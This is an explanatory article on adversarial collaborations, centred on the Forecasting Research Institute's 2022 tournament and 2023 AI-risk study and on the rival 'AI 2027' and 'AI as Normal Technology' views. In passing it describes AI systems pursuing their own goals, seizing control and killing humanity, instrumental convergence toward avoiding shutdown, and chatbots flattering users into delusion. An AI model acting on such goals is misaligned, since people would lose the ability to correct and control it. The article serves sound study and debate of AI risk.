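# Adversarial collaborations and common-ground exercises on AI risk

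## What is an adversarial collaboration, and who are the two sides on AI risk?

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree. Before they gather any evidence, they agree on the question, the method and the results that would count against each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method, and psychologists have mostly used it on disputes that an experiment can test. Since 2022 researchers have also used it, and some looser versions of it, in the debate over whether advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 and an adversarial collaboration on AI in 2023. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" give opposed accounts of AI's future, and in November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement of what they both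 accept.

### Kahneman's proposal

Adversarial collaboration grew out of a failure to settle a disagreement by experiment. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman described how, some forty years earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they were both studying. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. When she finally designed a test of his view and the result went against him, he did the same.

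Kahneman used the phrase "15 IQ point benefit" for the advantage people gain in defending a theory once they know the result. Beforehand, they concede that an awkward result would hurt the theory, because the extra assumption needed to explain it is hard to think of. Once they know the result, they can work backward to a slightly amended theory, which is much easier. This matters for any exercise in which people say what would change their minds, because they answer before they know the result and may later find an amendment they hadn't thought of.

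Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" in print and demonstrated the method. They disagreed about a well-known error. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig held that the error goes away when the question asks for numbers of people instead of probabilities. He attributed any remaining errors to the word "and", because some readers took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean the two groups added together. He proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted that people would still make the error with that wording.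 Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, served as arbiter and collected the data.

In the first experiment, each student also estimated the number of high school teachers. Of 100 people like Linda, students estimated that about 40 fit the reworded feminist category, while other students estimated that only 25 were bank tellers of any kind, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then suggested dropping the extra item, and the gap disappeared (22 versus 21), which completely surprised Kahneman. He asked for a third experiment with five extra items, and the gap returned. None of the three had foreseen this pattern. Hertwig and Kahneman wrote separate interpretations and acknowledged at the start of the article that they still disagreed. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions eliminate it. Other researchers repeated the study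 in 2021 and found no support for the ambiguity account, though FORRT's entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, in an atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

The article is more useful for its protocol than for its findings about Linda. Before the study, participants name results that would change their minds at least somewhat and say how they would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it later. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. The arbiter keeps the data and may publish with one side if the other walks out. An *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal credited Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with a similar collaboration, which they had published in 1988, before the method had its name.

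The behavioral scientist Cory Clark and the psychologist Philip Tetlock later built the Adversarial Collaboration Project around the method at the University of Pennsylvania. The project has three rules. Each side must describe the other's position in a way the other finds fair. Both must agree beforehand that a test is fair and could change their minds. They must also publish together, whatever the result. The rule about tests matters most. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue in *Keep your enemies close* that the usual reforms in science cannot stop researchers from picking definitions that shield a favourite theory, but that an opponent working on the same study can. Tetlock also helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which made it easier to bring the method to AI.

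### What happened when other sciences tried it

Kahneman expected few conversions, saying in the lecture that "People don't change their minds". Two large recent studies mostly support him, for different reasons.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together psychologists who disagreed about which political camp holds its beliefs most rigidly. Some thought conservatives did, some saw no difference between left and right, and some thought people at both extremes did. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research and removed every one that any of them thought flawed. The only measure left was how far people revise a political belief after reading evidence for a claim. In two surveys of 6,181 Americans in total, a standard step toward conservatism went with about one point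 less revision on a scale from −100 to 100, and a step toward either extreme went with 1 to 1.5 points less.

All the rivals accepted these numbers. But they had deliberately not agreed in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, so they ended with two readings of the same tiny difference. Either it slightly favored the view that conservatives are more rigid, or it nearly proved that the political camps are alike. The factual dispute was now much smaller, but the rivals still disagreed about what counts as a meaningful effect, and more data of the same kind would not settle that.

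The obvious remedy is to agree before the test on what counts as passing. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, above all through the prefrontal cortex at the front. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's ability to influence itself, and places that network mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories approved the predictions, the criteria for failure and the interpretation of each outcome. Laboratories committed to neither theory then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures.

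Both theories made an important prediction that failed. Workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappears as well as when it appears, but none of the 655 electrodes in that region picked up this pattern. Integrated information theory predicts lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find. The article gives no verdict, and each camp wrote its own interpretation. Ferrante and colleagues had themselves noted that a theorist could respond to a failed prediction by revising the claim about where in the brain consciousness sits and keeping the mathematical core, which the experiment did not test.

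The experiment drew heavy criticism. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that 124 researchers had already signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and complaining that the experiment did not test the theory's fundamental claims. One of them, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, saw no sign that the results had affected either theory. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that Kahneman had advised the team early on that even a decisive result would probably convert nobody. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who admired the study, told Zimmer that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

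Participants describe the method slightly more favourably. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the other 41% gave answers too qualified to classify. None said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the researchers wrote to 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The answers are also recollections rather than beliefs measured before and after.

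At least one adversarial collaboration was a cleaner success. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues addressed a dispute about how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The open question was whether they overestimate more when the same group is a minority where they live. Two experiments found that they do, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The question was narrow and could be answered with a number within one study, unlike disputes over theories of consciousness or forecasts about the year 2100.

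### Three outcomes to keep apart

"Agreement" can refer to three different outcomes of these projects. Two opponents may come to understand each other well enough that each can state the other's view to the other's satisfaction. They may agree on particular claims. Or one of them may change their conclusion about how likely an AI catastrophe is or what to do about it.

Kahneman's favourite collaboration shows that two people can understand each other and settle real claims without giving up their opposing outlooks. He spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the intuitions of experts as much as Kahneman distrusted them. They became warm friends and agreed on three conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust, but Klein remained an admirer of intuition and Kahneman a critic.

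### Four formats

No one can run an experiment that would settle the argument about AI risk. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* warns that the method probably works less well when a dispute is mainly about values, or when the sides do not agree on what counts as evidence. The AI dispute has both problems to some degree, especially disagreement about evidence. Organisers have therefore kept parts of Kahneman's design and replaced others.

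A persuasion tournament uses forecasts instead of an experiment. Participants estimate the probabilities of the same events, read and challenge each other's reasoning, and estimate again, usually with prizes at stake. The organisers can then measure whether anyone's estimates changed. They cannot tell who is right about a distant event, or whether a participant whose estimate stayed the same understood the other side's case and rejected it or never understood it.

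The search for cruxes is closer to the original idea. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants propose questions whose answers will be known within a few years, and say how much each possible answer would change their estimate. This can show whether two people disagree about something they will both see soon or about something much further off. But participants are only promising to change their estimates, as Kahneman and Treisman did, and they may not keep those promises.

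Opponents can also write a joint statement of what they both accept. Kahneman once did this with two former friends who had attacked one of his papers. Instead of the usual reply and counter-reply, he proposed a single article that began with the points of agreement and then gave both views on the rest. A joint statement is good evidence of which sentences both sides will sign, but it doesn't test whether they are true, and two people can sign the same sentence while meaning different things by it.

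Public argument about AI is still mostly ordinary debate, in essays, podcasts and replies to them. Kahneman called the scientific version "angry science" and complained mainly that critics attack the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent's position. A good debate can show an audience how well each case withstands hostile criticism. But because nobody says beforehand what would count as losing, neither side has to concede.

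### The two sides on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants in its 2023 study by their estimates of AI risk. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 10% or more, counting both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The "skeptic" group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%.

The two groups disagree about the probability of one particular kind of outcome, which is separate from their general mood about technology, so "pessimists" and "optimists" are poor labels for them. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still thinks it far more likely than not that humanity will come through. Many skeptics regard even a 1% risk as high, which is reasonable when 1% of the world's population is about eighty million people. A skeptic may also expect AI to do a great deal of damage short of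 catastrophe.

"AI 2027" is the best-known statement of the concerned view. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a story told in dated episodes, in which AI speeds up AI research. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the best model in the scenario becomes a superhuman coder by March 2027 and works at thirty times a human's speed. Systems like this help to build better AI researchers, which build still better ones, and within months AI is far beyond human ability in every field. The leading American company sees signs that its AI is pursuing goals of its own, but a Chinese rival is close behind and slowing down looks dangerous. In one ending, the race goes on and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the developers slow down and regain control, which leaves a handful of people holding enormous power.

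Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the rival view the same month in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because new methods must be invented, turned into products and then slowly adopted by people and organisations, and each stage can only go so fast. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they think people can stay in control of advanced AI without a scientific breakthrough. They favour policies that build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from unforeseen harms, and think drastic measures to hold back superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI proves to be normal technology.

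Narayanan and Kapoor's title has caused some confusion. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting something very like human-level general AI within a few decades, and concludes that "normal" is the wrong word for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered readers in September 2025 in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they deny being AI skeptics. They point to harms already under way, such as chatbots that flatter users into delusion, and expect others that nobody can predict. They write that faster progress in AI's abilities would not refute their view, even if AI began to improve itself, because the limits that matter lie outside the technology, in institutions and in the work of putting AI to use.

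That last claim makes the two views hard to reconcile. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", had written a long response that treated self-improving AI as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it was not a crux for them, and that they would have named quite different questions as decisive. They also doubt that a coherent middle position exists, because each view rests on its own account of how technology changes society. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong. Even so, they were already working with the "AI 2027" team on the joint statement, and thought it more important to find policies that both sides could support than to agree on beliefs.

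## Did the 2022 forecasting tournament bring experts and superforecasters together?

The Forecasting Research Institute first tried to bring the two sides together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurately forecasting short-term world events. The two groups disagreed about AI almost as much at the end of the tournament as at the start.

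### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts included 32 people who worked on AI, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. The other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction very seriously. About 42% of them had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

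According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed a four-stage process to reward accurate predictions and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, where the two groups could argue with each other for the first time. Each team wrote up its reasoning in a wiki, and in the last stage participants read another team's wiki. They could revise their forecasts along the way.

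Paying people for accuracy about the year 2100 is difficult because feedback comes very slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began. For questions with answers due by 2030, the organisers used a standard scoring rule, which pays forecasters more the higher the probability they gave to what happened. For later questions, they scored each forecast by how close it came to the median forecast of other participants, excluding anyone the forecaster had talked to. They also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other people's forecasts well.

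Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, pointed out in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that the rule for later questions gave people a reason to follow the group and to ignore evidence that was hard to put into words. He also thought the rewards were small enough that the wish to be accurate may have mattered more. Still, someone who believed the risk was 30%, and expected most others to say 2%, would have scored better by reporting a lower number.

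### What each group predicted

The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, a much lower bar than the "existential catastrophe" in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. The tournament's medians for AI come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' report on that later study. The totals for all causes come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, published in July 2023.

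| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert in the field | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Measured in percentage points, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, with biological threats in between. Their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by about 2.6 points for AI and less than half a point for nuclear war. The ratios were similar, though, with the experts' estimate about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The experts were more worried about every risk, and the gap in points was so wide for AI partly because both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause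 extinction. The median superforecaster thought extinction by AI was about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear war, and put the chance of extinction by an engineered pathogen at only 0.01%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. Their views on AI therefore at least partly reflected how dangerous they thought the world was in general, which an argument about AI alone is unlikely to change.

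Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and financial incentives for persuading others made little difference. In McCluskey's reading, superforecasters became more skeptical of AI risk during the discussions, but AI experts' estimates fell further, so the gap between the two groups narrowed somewhat. General existential-risk experts showed no clear pattern. One expert who commented on McCluskey's account remembered persuading quite a few people to take the risk more seriously, but accepted that this had little effect overall.

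Discussion had more effect on a question about the cost of the computing power used in the largest AI experiment. The AI experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million, which brought them close to everyone else but probably made their forecast worse. By July 2023, McCluskey had seen an estimate that Anthropic's next model might cost as much as $150 million, while the skeptics' forecast for 2030 was only $100 million. Convergence therefore isn't always a sign that a discussion went well.

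The exact percentages may also depend on the format in which people answered. In a separate survey of the public, the organisers found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested this. It would be unwise to read much into the difference between, say, 0.38% and 0.5%. The format is less likely to explain the gap between the two groups, since both answered in the same one.

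### Agreement about the near future

The organisers compared the forecasts of the participants most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators and found a surprising amount of agreement. For example, the skeptics forecast that the largest AI experiment in 2030 would cost $100 million, not far from the more worried participants' forecast of $156 million. Different expectations for the next few years therefore mostly don't explain why the two groups disagreed about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues report the same pattern for experts and superforecasters, who often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

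This finding shaped the work that followed. Suppose two people expect much the same AI systems in 2030, but one puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and the other at 0.1%. Waiting until 2030 will not settle their argument if things go as they both expect. They must either disagree about something later, such as what very capable AI will do or how well people will respond to it, or draw different conclusions from the same events. Asking them for cruxes could help show which, but the tournament had not done this systematically.

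Experts and superforecasters disagreed on some near-term questions. The median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2030 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, while the median superforecaster expected this in 2035. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

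### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. (McCluskey counted 59 questions; the total of 172 presumably treats each date as a separate question.) *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public.

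Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. They would be much less useful for predicting an unprecedented event such as extinction caused by AI.

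Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Three of the questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. For the scores that models reached, experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, while superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

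The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, while experts had forecast 2030 and superforecasters 2035. Experts had put the chance of this outcome at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Across all four AI questions, experts assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The climate questions may partly explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. Both groups expected too much progress on these questions, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological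 progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI could therefore reflect a general optimism about technology as much as special knowledge of AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so short-term accuracy gave no reason to prefer either side's view of the long term.

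The more worried group did better on the AI questions, which are more relevant to AI risk than questions about hydrogen prices. The superforecasters' misses are a good reason to doubt their expectations about the speed of AI progress. But there were only four AI questions, and a general underestimate of AI would skew all four forecasts. The outcomes are also weak evidence about whether powerful AI would lead to extinction, which the two sides disputed even when they expected the same progress. A superforecaster could accept that AI succeeded at the Olympiad ten years earlier than expected and still think that killing everyone would be very hard.

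### Why so few minds changed

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. People weighing evidence impartially should have moved toward each other after four months of sharing their best arguments. Motivated reasoning is easier when nobody will find out for decades whether a forecast was right. Consistent with this, strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, when the results would soon be known. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

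The pattern is suggestive, but it has another explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The ordinary short-term forecasts were also too low on AI, so extreme ones would sometimes have scored better.

Participants and readers mostly blamed the tournament itself. Damien Laird, who wrote a post-mortem, noticed that team members posted fewer comments and chat messages as the months went on. Other participants remembered working with a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Some wished they could have talked by video. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Many of those experts had already left when the mixed teams met, and many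 people were tired by then.

McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. They asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also suspected mild peer pressure. On the question about extinction by AI, 88 superforecasters gave answers but only 27 domain experts did, along with 44 experts from other fields.

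His more serious complaint was that he hadn't noticed anyone among the experts with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he had met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the organisers say that their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading companies and universities, as well as graduate students and think-tank researchers. At least one participant on the skeptical side similarly thought that most of the people who feared AI understood machine learning only superficially.

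Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", doubted that the skeptics had properly understood the case for worry. Rosenberg and colleagues quote him suggesting that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them. McCluskey's experience partly supports this. Many of the superforecasters he dealt with thought recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. His main success was with a participant who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable.

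If Alexander's explanation is right, better discussion would bring the skeptics closer to the experts. The motivated reasoning that Karger and colleagues describe could persist however much discussion there was. The institute designed its 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to test the critics' objections, and found moderate evidence against those objections.

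## How did the 2023 adversarial collaboration work, and did anyone change their mind?

The Forecasting Research Institute's second attempt was smaller than the tournament and much more intensive. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most changed their forecasts, but nobody switched sides, and the biggest changes had more to do with the news than with the debate.

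The institute changed the design in response to complaints about the old one. Ezra Karger, who worked on both studies, said in a September 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the institute wanted to see whether the disagreement would persist if people concentrated on a single risk and engaged more with each other's arguments. It therefore added moderators and video calls, and looked for better advocates of the worried side.

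### Who took part

The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament. The institute picked people whose careful reasoning and collaborative manner had impressed its researchers or other participants.

The institute recruited the eleven concerned participants differently. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended the first candidates. The institute then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. It wanted worried people who could present their case clearly. Several of them also had strong public records in short-term forecasting, so the two sides were not simply good forecasters and people who understood AI.

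The two groups did not match the 10% and 1% thresholds exactly. Three of the concerned participants started at 10% or lower, and two of the skeptics started above 1%. The institute had chosen the skeptics by their forecasts of extinction, while the new question also covered a permanent collapse, which helps explain the mismatch. To count, a collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below one million, for at least a million years.

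That definition is very demanding, and some people who worry about AI expect disasters that would not meet it. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. An AI could seize control, run a booming economy and still keep some people alive. The study's organisers replied that they had tried a broader definition but couldn't turn it into a question with a clear answer. Their advisers from the concerned side had thought the narrow version covered enough of what mattered.

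The researchers also checked whether the groups disagreed only about how few people would survive. They asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median concerned participant said 32%, and the median skeptic said 1%. The skeptics thought this was much more likely than an existential catastrophe, but the two groups were still far apart.

### Eight weeks of argument

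The institute first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

Most of the debate took place on a private forum, where participants explained their forecasts and challenged each other's. Moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative.

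Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one person from the other group. Each was supposed to summarize the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated and recorded about 35 of these hour-long calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

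The institute asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the institute would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics' extra reading and question sessions explain part of the difference, but Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines. Because the skeptics put in more hours and the concerned participants had no comparable course of reading in the case against worry, the study was a much more thorough test of whether long exposure to the opposing case would move skeptics than of whether it would move concerned participants.

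### How far the forecasts moved

These were the two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

(The individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list for the end of the study give the concerned group a mean of 23.4%, but nothing depends on the difference.)

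The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Each median changed by a fifth, but a fifth of 0.1% is only 0.02 percentage points.

In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% because the participant in the middle lowered their forecast from 25% to 20%. If that participant hadn't changed their forecast, the median would have stayed at 25% despite the group's other changes.

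The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly, but their mean fell because the two most worried skeptics lowered their forecasts, from 3% to 2% and from 1.5% to 1%. So it isn't clear that the skeptics as a group moved toward the other side.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, five kept them and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one kept the same number. The eleventh skeptic's forecast rose only because they had mistyped the first one. So 15 of the 22 participants deliberately changed their forecasts. That is a much larger share than the roughly one-third of scholars who reported a change of belief to Isch and colleagues, but a numerical forecast can pick up changes too small for anyone to call a change of mind.

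At the end, the most worried skeptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried concerned participant put it at 2.4%, so the two groups' estimates did not overlap. That concerned participant was closer to every skeptic than to the median of their own group. The group labels hide much of this variety, since the concerned group included estimates of both 2.4% and 55%.

In their 2024 report, Rosenberg and colleagues described the overall movement as "mild convergence", and the report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers instead to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, which is a better description of these numbers.

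### Why they moved

The six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave these reasons:

| Start | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without humanity dying out immediately |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness made a slowdown and coordination more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of extinctions after *Homo sapiens* appeared was less bleak than expected |
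| 21% | 18% | Useful regulation, at least in the EU and US, now seemed somewhat likely |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

Three of the six cited society's response to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and the public and regulators were starting to pay attention. The participant who went from 60% to 30% mentioned a public statement on AI risk by most of the field's leading figures. Members of the concerned group lowered their estimates by 55 percentage points in total, and these three account for 38 of those points, including that participant's 30. The person whose change moved the median was also among the three.

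Events therefore seem to have moved the concerned group more than the skeptics' arguments did, although the two are hard to separate. The participant who went from 21% to 18% credited "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which they had hardly considered in their original forecast. Skeptics repeatedly argued during the project that people would react to dangerous AI and that forecasts had to allow for this. That argument may have helped the participant see why the news mattered. To find out, the institute would have needed a comparison group of similar people who followed the same news without joining the debate.

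The concerned participants also had not predicted this change. When the institute asked how particular policies would affect their estimates, they often expected very little change. Then governments and the public began to pay attention, and a few of these participants changed their estimates substantially. Cruxes depend on participants predicting what would change their estimates.

The participant whose forecast fell from 65% to 55% credited the forum discussions and the short forecasting exercises. But the skeptics would hardly see this as a move toward their view, since the participant had only shifted some probability from extinction to futures in which AI takes over and people survive for a while, perhaps because the AI needs time to use up the Earth's resources.

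The debate had clearer but tiny effects on the skeptics. The largest increase was from 0.4% to 1.1%, by a participant who had become worried about a period in which AIs would be taking more and more control from humans without yet being clearly superior, which might lead to conflict. This participant also now thought it more likely that an AI would have no connection with human beings.

Another skeptic started at 3% and raised their forecast after discussing instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals tend to share some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. They had also learned that someone in the project rated the risk higher than they had assumed. But they kept thinking about the question after the exercise formally ended, and finished at 2%. One reason was the prospect of regulation, which reassured people on both sides.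 This skeptic thought it was likely to restrict open-source AI and make the technology stagnate.

Some participants changed their forecasts for reasons that had little to do with what the other side said. One skeptic worked through a chain of questions from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and got a probability about a hundred times lower than their existing forecast. They explained that they had been "hedging up" and cut the forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%. Another doubled an already reduced forecast because most people's were higher. A third raised theirs after noticing that a disaster before 2100 would count even if the last people died much later, then reversed part of the increase after working out how many deaths the economic threshold implied.

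One skeptic, who had started at one in 100 million, realised during a call that this forecast must be too low. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, and that any change would almost certainly be upward.

The logic is sound, because a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who sees a 50% chance of keeping their current number and a 50% chance of multiplying it by ten should raise it to 5.5 times its current value today. This participant went up by a factor of ten and eventually settled on one in a million, after "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes". When probabilities are this small, even a hundredfold change can mean very little.

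News may also have affected the forecasts in the 2022 tournament. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' started at 0.5% and fell only a little. He thought persuasion might explain the experts' drop, but so might the growing attention to AI safety at the time.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

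Scott Alexander suspected that the skeptics had never properly taken in the case for worry. To test this, the institute asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

The lists were similar. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real examples. The concerned participants attributed all three arguments to them. They also reported the skeptics' view that people could probably keep dangerous AI under control.

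Skeptics, in turn, correctly reported that the concerned group thought AI was advancing very fast, that past events were a poor guide to something so new, and that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, was technically difficult. They also mentioned instrumental convergence and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless. One skeptic, called "Blake" in the report, wrote as if from the concerned group, arguing its case and complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

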